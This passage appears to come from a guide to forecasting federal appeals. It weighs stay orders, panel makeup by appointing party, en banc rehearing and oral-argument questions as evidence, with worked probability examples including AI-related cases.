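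Two other differences, however, suggest that stay decisions would be less predictive in AI cases. Marouf and colleagues included appeals that failed for reasons such as the immigrant not paying the fee or not filing a brief. If judges rarely grant stays in such cases, including them makes stay decisions look more predictive than they would among appeals that both sides argue in full. Commercial cases also differ because a company that stands to lose only money may be denied a stay however strong its appeal is, since a later payment can make up the loss.

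The immigration ratios are still a reasonable starting point for an order without reasons. If a civil appeal has a 13% chance of reversal, an unexplained stay would raise that to about 19% using the sliding-scale ratio and 30% using the stricter one. A refusal would lower it to 7% or 10%. The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay before ruling against it, but most appellants lose with or without a refusal. If the judges explain that they expect the appeal to succeed, a forecaster should estimate a chance well above 30%.

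### Supreme Court emergency orders

A stay from the Supreme Court ought to be a better guide, because the same nine justices normally decide both the stay and the case. *On the Roberts Court, A Grant of a Stay* (Blackman, 2017) lists the cases since Roberts became Chief Justice in which the Court granted a stay or an injunction and then agreed to hear the dispute. The Court reversed or vacated the lower court's ruling, at least in part, in 22 of the 24 cases.

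That record is less impressive than it looks. Blackman classes ten of the 22 as cases in which the Court vacated the ruling and sent the case back to the lower courts, so they could not have been affirmances. Excluding those ten, the Court reversed in 12 of 14 cases, or 86%. It usually reverses 70–75% of the cases it decides, so the odds of reversal after a stay were only 2 to 3 times the usual odds. Blackman attributes the pattern largely to Justice Kennedy, then the usual swing vote. He had not dissented from the stay in any of the 22 cases and later voted with the majority against the lower court in each.

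In *A Response to The Foreshadow Docket*, McFadden and Kapoor (2026) report that, outside death penalty cases, stays from the Supreme Court have forecast the merits decision "in virtually every case", a finding from their own research published in 2021. McFadden, a federal trial judge, and Kapoor, a Justice Department official, argue that lower courts should treat many emergency orders as precedent, and show that lower courts often do. They are replying to the legal scholar Bert Huang, who regards an emergency ruling as a temporary guess about the law that the Court can revise.

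Justices have supported both readings. In 2022 Justice Elena Kagan wrote that by granting relief in one case the Court had signaled its view of the merits. The same year, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a stay letting Alabama use a disputed voting map was "not a decision on the merits." He was right about that case, because in 2023 the Court ruled 5–4 against Alabama, and Kavanaugh, who had supported the stay, voted with the majority. This exception came after the research behind McFadden and Kapoor's claim about "virtually every case".

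A specific argument also supports the second reading. In *Trump v. Boyle*, in July 2025, the Court let President Trump remove three members of a consumer safety agency while their case continued. ABA Journal's *Emergency docket orders should 'inform' courts in similar cases, SCOTUS says* reports that the Court relied on reasoning from an earlier order, which held that the government risks more harm if it has to let a removed official keep working than the official does if wrongly kept from working. A justice could accept that without having decided whether the removals were lawful. The Court added that its interim orders are "not conclusive as to the merits" but should guide lower courts in similar cases.

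Because of that guidance, a Supreme Court stay is a stronger signal of how lower courts will rule than of how the Court itself will rule later. A lower court may follow the stay out of duty, so the stay partly causes the next ruling. Kavanaugh has called this a "lock-in effect". The justices are under no such pressure when the case returns to them.

### The record from 2025 and 2026

Few of the cases in which the Court recently issued emergency orders have reached a merits ruling. The clearest match between an order and a later ruling is *Trump v. Slaughter*. In September 2025 the Court allowed the president to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission, despite *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that protected such officials. The Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Trump v. Slaughter* summarizes Kagan's dissent, which treated the order as a preview of the end of that precedent.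 The Court overturned the precedent on June 29, 2026, according to Outside the Beltway's *Trump Loses Three Big Supreme Court Cases* (2026). *Boyle* and the order before it concerned the same power to remove officials, so a forecaster should count the three orders as one successful prediction.

Four other stays from these two years have not produced a ruling to compare:

- The Court let a ban on transgender people serving in the military take effect in May 2025. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal that October and still had not ruled when SCOTUSblog reported on the case in 2026.
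- The plaintiffs in a dispute over a New York congressional map dropped their case after a stay in March 2026, as Blackman (2026) reports in *For Staten Island, The Interim Docket Is The Final Docket*.
- The Court granted a stay without explanation on September 29, 2026 in *D.V.D.*, a case about deporting people to countries other than their own. It set argument for December 9, according to Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*.
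- The ballroom stay was still only an interim order when the Court granted it at the end of August, and the appeal had yet to run its course.

One of these five disputes is a match, and the other four have no result. The five are also not a random sample, so they add little to Blackman's older count.

An order that leaves a lower court's ruling in force can also mislead forecasters. In early 2026, lower courts had blocked the government from ending Haitians' and Syrians' temporary protected status, which shields people from deportation to dangerous countries. The Supreme Court put off the government's requests for a stay and agreed to hear the cases quickly, as Vladeck describes in *217. The Virtues and Vices of "Certiorari Before Judgment"*. The government won in June, according to Birle (2026) in *Supreme Court continues trend of saving biggest cases for final days*, so anyone who had predicted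 a loss from the lack of a stay would have been wrong.

Overall win rates at the emergency stage are of little use for prediction. *Supreme Court Abuse of the Shadow Docket Under Trump* (Bannon, 2026) found that the Court had sided with the administration in 80% of its emergency rulings. But the administration chooses which losses to take to the Court, and SCOTUSblog quotes an estimate that it has taken a couple dozen out of hundreds, presumably the ones it thought it could win. Other applicants do much worse. Vladeck counted 21 grants among the full Court's 133 emergency rulings in the term that began in October 2025, and 31 among 140 in the term before. Most applicants are refused, so a refusal is only weak evidence about their cases.

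### The tariff stay

In May 2025 the Court of International Trade struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. On June 10 the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in trade cases, let the government keep collecting them during the appeal. On August 29 it ruled 7–4 that the law did not authorize the tariffs. The same eleven judges took part in both Federal Circuit decisions, so the different outcomes were not due to a change of panel.

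Forecasters had reason to discount the stay. In a short order, the judges wrote that both sides had substantial arguments, and they did not predict a winner. They also skipped the usual three-judge panel and scheduled a hearing before the full court for July 31. This suggests they found the question difficult and wanted to avoid disrupting trade policy during the few weeks they needed to answer it.

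The court's next step is even better evidence that a stay can be about harm alone. It ruled that the tariffs were unlawful but left them in force until mid-October so that the government could go to the Supreme Court. The judges had already publicly rejected the government's position on the merits, even though the continued collection of tariffs might have suggested the opposite.

### Reading an order

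A forecaster can judge how much weight an order deserves by asking five questions.

1. Did the judges discuss the merits? If they explained why the applicant will probably win, the order is a real forecast. Reasons that concern only delay, money or disruption should barely move the estimate. Sometimes the discussion covers just part of the case. In 2024 the Supreme Court refused to revive a federal education rule partly because the government had not shown that the disputed definition could be separated from the rest, as McFadden and Kapoor explain. That was a view on one issue, and it left the legality of the whole rule open.

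2. Who signed it? An order from a single judge is usually administrative. An order from a full panel or the full Court at least shows that a majority was willing to act.

3. Did anyone dissent? A dissent often contains the discussion of the merits that the majority left out, as Kagan's did in *Slaughter*. It also shows how narrow the majority is. After the 5–4 ballroom stay, one justice changing sides would be enough to change the result.

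4. Did the court expedite the case? A faster schedule shortens the harm from waiting and so makes a stay less necessary. The justices gave this as a further reason for their refusal in the education case. A refusal that comes with an early hearing date is therefore weaker evidence against the applicant than a refusal alone.

5. Will the same judges decide the appeal? In the immigration study, separate panels ruled on the stay and on the appeal, which is one likely source of the errors. When the panel is the same, the order is evidence of how those particular judges see the case, though the tariff judges show that this is no guarantee.

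In *D.V.D.*, the full Court granted the stay, and the same justices will hear the argument on December 9, but they gave no reasons for the stay. Blackman's figure for argued cases would give the government about an 86% chance of at least a partial win. Since that figure comes from only 14 cases and an earlier Court, 80% is a more prudent forecast.

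## Who is on the panel

A forecaster usually has to start predicting an appeal before knowing which judges will decide it. The forecast should change when the court names the three judges, because judges differ in how they tend to rule. In most kinds of appeal, however, knowing which party's presidents appointed them changes the forecast by only a few percentage points.

### How courts assign judges

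Federal law requires three-judge panels but lets each circuit decide how to form them (Chilton and Levy, 2015, *Challenging the Randomness of Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals*). Some circuits give the job to the chief judge and others to a senior administrator.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Handbook of Practice and Internal Procedures* (2025), the clerk assigns judges in threes to the court's sitting days for a whole term, trying to pair each active judge with every other active judge for the same number of weeks. A computer program then gives each case a date, generally taking the oldest first. It avoids judges with known conflicts of interest and keeps a balanced mix of cases. The Fourth Circuit's *FAQs* describe a similar program, which also sends cases, when possible, to judges who have dealt with them before.

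A forecaster can sometimes work out the panel early. When the Supreme Court sends a case back to the D.C. Circuit, the same three judges get it again. A panel that already has one case may take a related one. Stay requests go to a "special panel" of rotating judges, whose names the court does not publish in advance. If those judges have studied the merits closely, they may keep the appeal. Their names are on the stay order.

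Otherwise a new panel takes over, sometimes including a judge from the earlier one. In July 2024, Judge Neomi Rao was on a D.C. Circuit panel that refused to freeze a Biden administration rule on power plant emissions. She was then among the three judges assigned to hear the case itself that December, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit selects judges for Biden power plant rule showdown*.

### How random the draw is

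Many studies of judges assume that courts form panels at random. Chilton and Levy tested this on 10,364 panels that heard arguments in the twelve regional circuits between September 2008 and August 2013. For each circuit, they simulated drawing the same number of panels at random from the judges who had actually sat, and repeated this 100,000 times. They compared the number of Republican appointees on the real and simulated panels.

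The D.C., Second, Eighth and Ninth Circuits differed from the simulations by more than chance would easily explain. The Ninth was the clearest case, with 505 panels without a Republican appointee, compared with an expected 442. When Chilton and Levy counted repeated sittings by the same judges within a week as one panel, only the Second and Ninth still stood out.

These departures may have innocent explanations. Courts space out judges' sittings, work around vacations and let semi-retired "senior" judges choose when to sit. Levy interviewed 35 judges and senior administrators in five circuits and called strictly random selection "a myth", according to Southern California Appellate News' *Are panels really random?* (2017). Levy argues in *Panel Assignment in the Federal Courts of Appeals* that courts can have valid reasons to depart from random selection.

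Panel selection has also been deliberately manipulated. According to Wiggin and Dana's *How Fair Are Appellate Panel Selections*, the Fifth Circuit's chief judge in the 1960s, Elbert Tuttle, arranged for at least two liberal judges to sit on each panel so that the court would enforce desegregation.

Modern departures from random assignment are too small to matter much for forecasting. The Ninth Circuit's 63 extra panels raised the share of panels with no Republican appointee from 19% to 22%. A random draw is therefore a good approximation if the forecaster draws from the right pool of judges.

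### When the names come out

The table shows how much notice some circuits give. It combines the D.C. Circuit's handbook, a 2024 list in Carlton Fields' *Prepping for the Panel (Or Not)*, the Federal Circuit's *Daily Schedule*, and an older source, The Race to the Bottom's *Random Assignment of Judges at the Court of Appeals*. Most circuits not in the table give a week or ten days' notice.

| Circuit | When the court names the panel |
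|---|---|
| D.C. | Usually 30 days before argument |
| Eighth | About a month before argument |
| Third | 18 days before the panel's first sitting day |
| First, Fifth | A week before the session |
| Second | About a week before argument |
| Fourth, Seventh | The day of argument |
| Federal | One hour before argument |

In the last three circuits, the judges' names are barely a separate signal because their questions follow within hours. In the D.C. Circuit, the panel remains the newest evidence for a month.

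The D.C. Circuit used to name its panels much earlier, when it set the argument date and before the parties had filed their briefs. Harry Edwards, then its chief judge, explained the policy in a 1998 letter that The Race to the Bottom quotes. The main aim was the parties' convenience, but the judges also thought some parties might settle to avoid certain panels. Edwards considered it a "false assumption" that anyone could predict the result from the names, but he was happy for the court to have fewer cases.

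Jordan (2007), in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, found signs that the court's policy of announcing panels early encouraged settlement, but described the effect as "far from dramatic". The court has since dropped the policy. Early announcement could also distort the record that forecasters learn from. If appellants with weak cases settled whenever they drew an unfriendly panel, the appeals that panel decided would be unusually strong, and the difference between friendly and unfriendly panels would look smaller than it was.

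### Party and outcomes

Researchers usually classify judges by the party of the president who nominated them. This is a crude measure of a judge's views, but it is public and takes no judgment to apply.

An influential 1997 study by the legal scholar Richard Revesz found that the appointing president's party was associated with how judges ruled in challenges to Environmental Protection Agency decisions. In 2004 Cass Sunstein and co-authors extended the approach to about 5,000 published decisions on contested subjects such as abortion, affirmative action and sex discrimination. They found party differences in many of these areas, with criminal appeals among the exceptions. They warned that the two parties' appointees were far less likely to differ on other subjects.

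Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, tested that warning on about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, including the unpublished ones that make up most of the courts' work. (The version published in 2025 uses about 640,000.) Cohen sorts most of the decisions into six categories in which one side is apparently weaker, such as a prisoner against the prison authorities. Cohen counts a win for the weaker side if it appeals and gets at least a partial reversal or a remand, or if the stronger side appeals and gets neither.

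The table gives the weaker side's success rate by the number of Democratic appointees on the panel.

| Kind of case | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal appeals | 11% | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Immigrants against the government | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| Individuals against institutions | 25% | 27% | 29% | 33% |
| Private parties against the federal government | 18% | 20% | 22% | 27% |
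| All six categories | 15% | 16% | 17% | 20% |

After Cohen adjusts for circuit, year, type of appeal and other factors, the weaker side's success rate across the six categories still rises from 13% with no Democratic appointees on the panel to 20% with three. In civil cases, the rise is about as large on contested subjects as on others. The rise is about 13 percentage points in published decisions (from 29%) and about 5 in unpublished ones (from 10%), which are similar increases relative to their starting rates. Cohen finds a difference in criminal appeals where Sunstein and his co-authors did not, which suggests that some of their null results came from having too few cases to detect a modest effect.

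About 97% of the decisions in Cohen's data are unanimous, and even among those, panels with more Democratic appointees favored the weaker side more often. Edwards and Patricia Wald, another former chief judge of the D.C. Circuit, had long argued that party is mostly irrelevant in the courts of appeals. Their best evidence was that judges of both parties nearly always agree, which suggests that the law leads them to the same answer. Cohen's finding weakens that evidence, because it implies that a different panel could have unanimously reached the opposite result in the same case.

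Edwards and Wald were closer to the truth about the size of the effect. A rise from 13% to 20% means that swapping the whole panel produces a net change of about 7 results in 100 cases. More results could change than that, since changes in opposite directions cancel out, but most appeals probably end the same way whichever judges hear them.

The trial judge's party also matters. Rajeev Dehejia and Cohen found that panels of Democratic appointees were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse Republican trial judges than Democratic ones, according to India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals*. Panels of Republican appointees were 3.6 points less likely to reverse trial judges of their own party. These gaps are sizable, given that the panels in Cohen's data reversed or remanded, at least in part, in only about 16% of cases.

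### A judge's leaning and the panel effect

A judge's vote depends partly on that judge's own leaning and partly on the other two judges on the panel. Researchers measure the effect of leaning by comparing Democratic and Republican appointees who sit with similar colleagues, and the effect of colleagues by comparing appointees of the same party who sit with different ones. If cases are assigned to panels at random, and Republican appointees side with an environmental agency more often when they sit with two Democratic appointees than with two Republican ones, their colleagues are probably the reason.

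Judges on a panel can persuade a colleague to change their vote. A majority may also soften its ruling to keep the peace or to avoid a critical dissent. And a judge who disagrees may join the majority anyway because a dissent takes time and will not change the result.

A lone Republican appointee changes a panel's rulings more than a lone Democratic appointee does. In Cohen's six categories combined, the weaker side's success rate is 15% before all-Republican panels and 16% when one of the three judges is a Democratic appointee. It is 20% before all-Democratic panels and 17% when one judge is a Republican appointee. Cohen suggests that Democratic majorities may be more open to persuasion or more willing to accommodate a colleague. A forecaster shouldn't assume that each judge moves the forecast by the same amount. On these figures, a panel with two Democratic appointees and one Republican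 is closer to an all-Republican panel than to an all-Democratic one.

Judges may also consider the views of judges outside their panel. The legal scholar Pauline Kim examined votes in sex discrimination cases to see whether panel effects came from judges trying to bring about or avoid review by a higher authority. Kim found no support for this with respect to the Supreme Court, but the preferences of the circuit's other judges did seem to matter. A plausible explanation is that the full circuit can rehear a case, which gives a panel that disagrees with it a reason for restraint.

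### Fields closest to AI disputes

Party is a less certain guide in AI disputes, because these studies mostly measured it on other kinds of case.

**Intellectual property.** A novelist suing an AI developer would fall into Cohen's category of individuals against institutions, where the weaker side's success rate rises from 25% to 33%. A newspaper company's suit against the same developer would fall outside that category because both sides are institutions. In cases between apparent equals, Cohen found that panels with more Democratic appointees were more likely to disturb the lower court's decision, regardless of which side had won there. Copyright disputes make up a small part of either group, so neither result tests copyright law. The data contain no patent appeals because they exclude the Federal Circuit, which hears them.

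Cohen cites a 1990 study by Donald Songer and Sue Davis that found party differences among judges in cases that included First Amendment disputes. Those cases end in 1986 and are a poor guide to which judges will favor a company that invokes free speech against a disclosure law. Cohen's method also fits such suits badly because it identifies institutions by words such as "Corp" in the parties' names. It might well treat *xAI v. Bonta* as a company against an individual, when the real opponent is the state of California.

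**Administrative law.** The evidence that party matters is better here. In addition to Revesz's work on environmental rules, a 2006 study by Thomas Miles and Sunstein found party differences in how judges applied the *Chevron* doctrine, which told courts to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so the size of those differences may not carry over. Revesz also suspected that Republican appointees deferred more to lower courts, but found no evidence of it in his small sample. Cohen later found evidence of it in private civil cases.

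Cohen has no separate category for national security cases. The closest covers cases between private parties and the federal government. In those cases, panels with more Democratic appointees reversed more often when the private party appealed, but the panel's party made no significant difference when the government appealed. If that pattern holds for AI procurement, the panel's makeup would matter more when a company appeals a district court loss than when the government does. A petition filed directly against an agency order, like Anthropic's, belongs to neither group.

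The Federal Circuit's ruling against President Trump's tariffs in August 2025 is a useful check on whether the appointing party predicts votes, because all eleven judges considered the same arguments. Six of the eight Democratic appointees and one of the three Republican appointees ruled against the tariffs. That is the expected pattern, but two of the four dissenters were Obama appointees. Vote totals across many suits against the administration are harder to interpret, since they also reflect where the plaintiffs chose to sue and which losses the government chose to appeal.

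### From the draw to the forecast

Before the court names a panel, a forecaster can calculate how likely each combination is. Suppose a circuit has seven Democratic appointees and four Republican appointees, as the D.C. Circuit did in 2016, according to Utility Dive. There are 165 ways to choose three of those eleven judges. All three are Democratic appointees in 35 of them, and exactly two are in 84 (21 pairs of Democratic appointees, each with any of the four Republican appointees). The chance of a majority of Democratic appointees is therefore 119 ÷ 165, or about 72%.

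The next table adds two sets of success rates for private litigants challenging the federal government. One set is Cohen's, and the other comes from an invented example in which political party matters far more.

| Democratic appointees on the panel | Ways to draw it | Chance of drawing it | Challenger wins (Cohen's rates) | Challenger wins (invented case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 35 | 21% | 27% | 80% |
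| Two | 84 | 51% | 22% | 65% |
| One | 42 | 25% | 20% | 35% |
| None | 4 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| Average over all draws | 165 | 100% | 22% | 59% |

The average in the last row is the right forecast until the judges are named. With Cohen's rates, even a panel of all Democratic appointees raises it only from 22% to 27%, and a panel with two Republican appointees lowers it to 20%. The likelihood ratios for these panels are about 1.3 and 0.9. An unexplained stay was stronger evidence in the immigration study, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.8.

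In the invented case, the same panel with two Republican appointees lowers the forecast from 59% to 35%. It is hard to decide which column a real dispute resembles. Cohen's rates are the safer default, though they probably understate the gap between panels in a case that ends in a published opinion. A forecaster who departs much further from them should have a reason specific to the case, such as earlier opinions by the same judges on the same question. Those opinions largely replace the party signal, so a forecaster should not count both in full.

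The calculation also depends on whether the pool includes senior judges, who sit on panels too. In 2020, Republican presidents had nominated 67% of senior judges and 55% of active judges. If two Republican-appointed senior judges were added to the pool in the example and sat as often as everyone else, the chance of a Democratic majority would fall from 72% to 56%. Senior judges usually sit less often, so the true figure would be between the two. Over a term, a forecaster can improve the estimate by counting how often each judge sits.

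### Rehearing by the full court

En banc review limits how far an unusual panel can move the law away from what most of the circuit's judges want. In the example, Democratic appointees are a majority of the active judges but have only a 72% chance of controlling the panel.

Full courts rehear fewer than 1% of cases. The D.C. Circuit's handbook, quoted in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, describes petitions for rehearing as "frequently filed but rarely granted". The article suggests that when the court grants one, it probably means to reverse the panel, much as the Supreme Court does when it takes a case.

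How much this changes a forecast depends on the chance of rehearing. In the invented case, a challenger before a panel with two Republican appointees has a 35% chance of winning. Suppose that, if the challenger loses, there is a 20% chance that the full court rehears the case and then a 70% chance that it rules for the challenger. The challenger's overall chance in the circuit is

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.44.

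Rehearing was already possible before the court named the panel, so the earlier forecast should also account for it. If the full court would step in only after a loss before a mostly Republican panel, the forecast of the circuit's final decision starts at 62% instead of 59%. Drawing such a panel then lowers that forecast by 18 points, to 44%, while the forecast of the panel's own ruling falls by 24 points. With a 1% chance of rehearing, the correction after the draw would be less than half a point, which a forecaster can ignore for most appeals.

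An estimate as high as 20% that the full court will rehear a case needs support from the case itself, such as the dissent in Anthropic's case. The court's partisan balance is not enough, because judges who think a panel got a case wrong may still not think it worth the full court's time.

Occasionally the full court hears a case from the start, as the Federal Circuit did with the tariffs. The D.C. Circuit did so in 2016 with the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, a rule limiting power plant emissions, and the plan's opponents lost any chance of drawing a favorable panel. After such an order, a forecaster should ignore the odds of drawing a particular panel and estimate the votes of the judges who will sit. That may not be the whole court. Merrick Garland, one of the seven Democratic appointees, did not take part in the Clean Power Plan case.

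## Questions at oral argument

After a court names the judges, the next public evidence of their views is usually the questions they ask the lawyers. At the Supreme Court, the side that gets more questions tends to lose, but the tendency is weak. Over the terms from 1979 to 2007, always picking the side with fewer questions would have been slightly less accurate than always picking the party that had asked the Court to overturn the decision below.

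### The first counts

John Roberts made the best-known count of questions at oral argument before he became Chief Justice. *Inquiring Minds Want to Know* (Johnson, Black and colleagues, 2009) reports that he took the first and last case from each argument session in the terms that began in 1980 and 2003, 28 cases in all. The side that was asked more questions lost 24 of them (86%). Roberts concluded that the secret of advocacy "is simply to get the Court to ask your opponent more questions".

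*The Illusion of Devil's Advocacy* (Shullman, 2004) also examined how helpful or hostile the questions were. Shullman attended ten arguments in the term that began in October 2002 and scored each question from 1 (most helpful to the lawyer) to 5 (most hostile). After the Court had decided seven of the cases, Shullman found that questions to the losing sides had averaged 3.80, while questions to the winning sides had averaged 2.87. Shullman then used this pattern to correctly predict the other three cases.

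Three correct predictions are weak evidence, especially because two of the cases challenged the same California sentencing law. The pattern also had an exception among the first seven cases. In *Moseley v. V Secret Catalogue*, a trademark dispute, the petitioner got slightly more questions, and slightly more hostile ones, but won unanimously. So Shullman's closing claim that the side with the fewest questions won every case is wrong.

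### Larger samples

*Inferring the Winning Party in the Supreme Court* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2010) covers 2,952 cases from the 1979 to 2007 terms. The petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn a lower court's decision, won 62% of them. Petitioners won 71% of the time when they got fewer questions than the respondent and 53% when they got more.

Those figures imply a likelihood ratio for reversal of about 1.5 when the respondent gets more questions and 0.7 when the petitioner does. Roberts's count implies a ratio of about 6, if the pattern was equally strong for both sides. Luck alone would rarely produce such a large difference between the two counts. They may have used different definitions, because the transcripts behind the larger study label everything a justice says as a question, even an apology.

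Petitioners who got more questions than their opponents still won slightly more often than they lost. Picking the side with fewer questions would have been right in about 59% of the cases, compared with 62% for always picking the petitioner. A forecaster should therefore use the question count to adjust a probability, and only rarely to choose the winner.

The size of the gap also matters. Both research teams measured its effect with logistic regression, a method that estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. In the model that Epstein and colleagues fitted, each additional question to the petitioner multiplies its odds of winning by about 0.98. For 25 additional questions, the effect is

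0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.6.

When both sides get the average of about 56 questions, the petitioner's chance of winning is about 63%. If the petitioner gets 25 more questions, its chance falls to 52% (95% confidence interval: 48% to 56%). If it gets 125 questions, its chance is 33%.

Johnson and colleagues found much the same in 2,086 cases from the 1979 to 1995 terms, after controlling for the Court's ideology, the direction of the lower court's decision and support from outside briefs. The chance of reversal was 64% when the two sides got equal numbers of questions and 39% when the petitioner got 50 more. But the standard deviation was about 25, so if the gaps followed a bell curve, the petitioner would get at least 50 more questions in only about one case in forty.

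Their model got 66% of outcomes right, compared with about 60% for always predicting reversal. Part of that improvement came from the other factors in the model, and they tested the model on the same cases they had used to fit it. Counting the justices' words instead of their questions raised the accuracy to 67.5%. The two studies don't independently confirm each other, because they cover some of the same Court terms and Epstein and colleagues started from a data set that two researchers from the earlier study had helped to build.

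The signal from question counts almost disappears in close cases. In 5–4 decisions that the petitioner won, the two sides received the same average number of questions, 57.5 each. In unanimous wins for the petitioner, the averages were 51 for the petitioner and 59 for the respondent. The count is therefore of little use to a forecaster who already expects a divided Court.

The number of questions is more informative when the federal government is a party. Government petitioners won 76% of their cases. In the model, the government has a 47% chance of winning if its lawyer gets 125 questions and the opponent gets an average number, but a 93% chance if the opponent gets 125 and the government's lawyer gets an average number. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the justices respect the solicitor general, whose office argues for the government, so a doubt that its lawyers cannot dispel is strong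 evidence of a weak case.

### Why the losing side gets more questions

One explanation is that justices follow up on unsatisfactory answers, so a lawyer with a poor case gets a long string of questions. A justice who doubts one side after reading the briefs may also press that side's lawyer to find out whether the doubts are justified.

The other explanation is that the justices are arguing with each other. After the argument, they discuss the case only briefly at a private conference, where they speak in order of seniority, so a persuadable colleague may have already taken a position before a junior justice speaks. At oral argument, a justice can expose the weaknesses of one side earlier, while the whole Court is listening. Former Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that judges' questions "may in fact be for the benefit of their colleagues". He also wrote that in a significant minority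 of cases he left the bench feeling differently about the case than when he arrived.

Epstein and colleagues conclude that both motives play a role. Kennedy's questions did not predict his own votes, but he tended to vote the way his colleagues' questions pointed. So did Thomas, who questioned only five lawyers in 229 cases. Their colleagues may have persuaded them, or all the justices may have noticed the same weakness in a lawyer's argument.

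The explanation matters when one justice dominates the argument. In an example from Epstein and colleagues, one justice asks the respondent 20 questions and the petitioner none, while the other eight each ask the petitioner three questions and the respondent one. The respondent gets 28 questions and the petitioner 24, although eight of the nine justices questioned the petitioner more. The total correctly predicts a win for the petitioner if those eight agreed with their colleague and saw no need to repeat those questions, but it predicts the wrong winner if they were showing their own doubts about the petitioner. A forecaster can't tell which from the counts alone and has to read what the eight asked.

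### Tone, voice and wording

Several researchers have tried to improve on counting questions by measuring how the justices speak. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (Dickinson 2019) summarizes some of their results. Ryan Black and colleagues used a dictionary of pleasant and unpleasant words and found that a side's probability of winning rose by about 20% when the justices used more unpleasant language towards its opponent. Their model was right 73% of the time, while always picking the petitioner would have been right in about 62% of cases over nearly the same years. Tone explains only part of that difference, because the model also used question counts and ideology.

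Bryce Dietrich and colleagues measured the pitch of the justices' voices, which tends to rise with emotion, and found that it predicted 56% of votes correctly. In Dickinson's sample, always predicting a vote to reverse would have been right 61% of the time. Pitch is a poor predictor by itself, but it may still be useful alongside other evidence.

Dickinson analyzed the wording of the questions in nearly 1,400 cases from the 1998 to 2015 terms. The data included every phrase of up to five words that a justice used, more than 15 million distinct phrases in all. Dickinson built a separate model for each justice and also tested each kind of information alone.

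| Information about a justice's questions | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Number and length | 58% |
| Timing and follow-up questions | 62% |
| Tone | 62% |
| Words and phrases | 64% |
| All four | 73% |
| Always predicting a vote to reverse | 61% |

None of the four kinds was much better than the simple guess, and question counts were worse. The combined figure of 73% probably overstates how well the models would forecast new cases. Dickinson split the cases at random into ten groups and predicted each group with a model trained on the other nine, so the models could learn from cases later than the ones they were predicting. Stiglitz avoids this design because cases from the same term share influences, such as the political climate, that a forecaster would not yet know about.

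Accuracy also varied by justice, from 52% for Sotomayor to 87% for Rehnquist, which is another reason for caution. Dickinson attributes the differences partly to how many arguments each model could learn from, but Rehnquist's model had only 557, while Breyer's had 1,383 and was 75% accurate.

Justices' questions are easy to misread. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg tended to vote against a side when she asked its lawyer "would you clarify one thing?" but for it when she said "may I ask you to clarify". Justice Kennedy often asked whether a lawyer wanted the Court to write an opinion adopting some extreme position. The question sounds hostile, but he tended to vote for the side he asked. He seems to have been looking for a more moderate rule that he could accept.

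Which justice questions a lawyer first is easier to observe, and that justice voted for the lawyer's side only about 40% of the time. Dickinson also found that, across all the justices, negative phrases were better predictors than positive ones, so a forecaster should give more weight to open criticism than to apparent help.

### What argument adds to other evidence

Most of these studies test how well questions predict rulings, but a forecaster already has the lower court's decision and the briefs, so it is more useful to know how much the argument adds to them. To test this, Stiglitz trained two versions of a language model on the same Supreme Court cases, one with information from oral argument and one without. Both then predicted rulings from the term that began in October 2024, which was not in their training data.

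| October 2024 term | With argument data | Without argument data | Always predicting reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes predicted correctly | 74% | 70% | 65% |
| Cases predicted correctly | 82% (46 of 56) | 71% (40 of 56) | 73% (41 of 56) |
| Affirmances the model predicted | 7 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Reversals the model wrongly predicted as affirmances | 2 of 41 | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 |

Without the argument data, the model got one fewer case right than someone who always predicted reversal. The Court usually reverses, and the argument data helped mainly by identifying cases in which it would affirm.

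The last two rows are enough to work out the likelihood ratio of a predicted affirmance, this time as evidence for affirmance rather than reversal:

- with argument data: (7 ÷ 15) ÷ (2 ÷ 41) ≈ 9.6
- without argument data: (3 ÷ 15) ÷ (4 ÷ 41) ≈ 2.

A ratio of 9.6 would be much stronger evidence than an unexplained stay or the makeup of a panel, but it comes from only nine predicted affirmances. The model wrongly predicted affirmance in two reversed cases. With three such errors, the ratio would have been 6.4, and with one, it would have been 19. A rough 95% confidence interval is 2 to 41. The interval for the model without argument data is 0.5 to 8, which includes 1, so that model's predicted affirmances may have been no evidence at all. The two intervals overlap widely, and the counts do not show how much of the improvement would last beyond one term.

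A ratio of about 4, roughly midway between the two estimates in proportional terms, is more prudent for a new case. The Court affirmed 15 of the 56 cases, so the starting odds were 15 to 41, or 0.37. Multiplying by 4 gives odds of about 1.5, which is a 59% chance of affirmance. A ratio of 9.6 would give 78%. A predicted reversal is less informative because the model predicted reversal for most cases. With argument data, a predicted reversal raised the chance of reversal only from 73% to 83%.

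These ratios reflect all the model's evidence, including the lower court's decision and the briefs, so the argument's own contribution is smaller than 9.6.

Argument data improved predictions much more for some justices than for others. Accuracy rose by ten percentage points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch and modestly for Roberts and Kagan. It barely changed, or fell slightly, for Kavanaugh, Barrett, Thomas and Alito. Stiglitz suggests that the justices with larger gains may reveal more in their questions, or that their votes may be harder to predict from the other documents. The second explanation seems to fit Gorsuch, whose votes the model predicted only about 55% of the time without argument data. Each justice cast only about 56 votes, so ten points is about six votes, and some of these differences are probably due to chance.

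If the pattern is real, it limits how much oral argument can help predict close cases. Sotomayor and Jackson are the Court's most liberal members and seldom cast the deciding vote on a Court with six conservatives. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett do so more often, but the argument did little to help the model predict their votes. The 11-point gain in accuracy for cases is therefore surprising, given a gain of only 4 points for votes. A few changed votes can reverse the predicted result in several cases, and with only 56 cases, the votes the model got right may have been decisive by chance.

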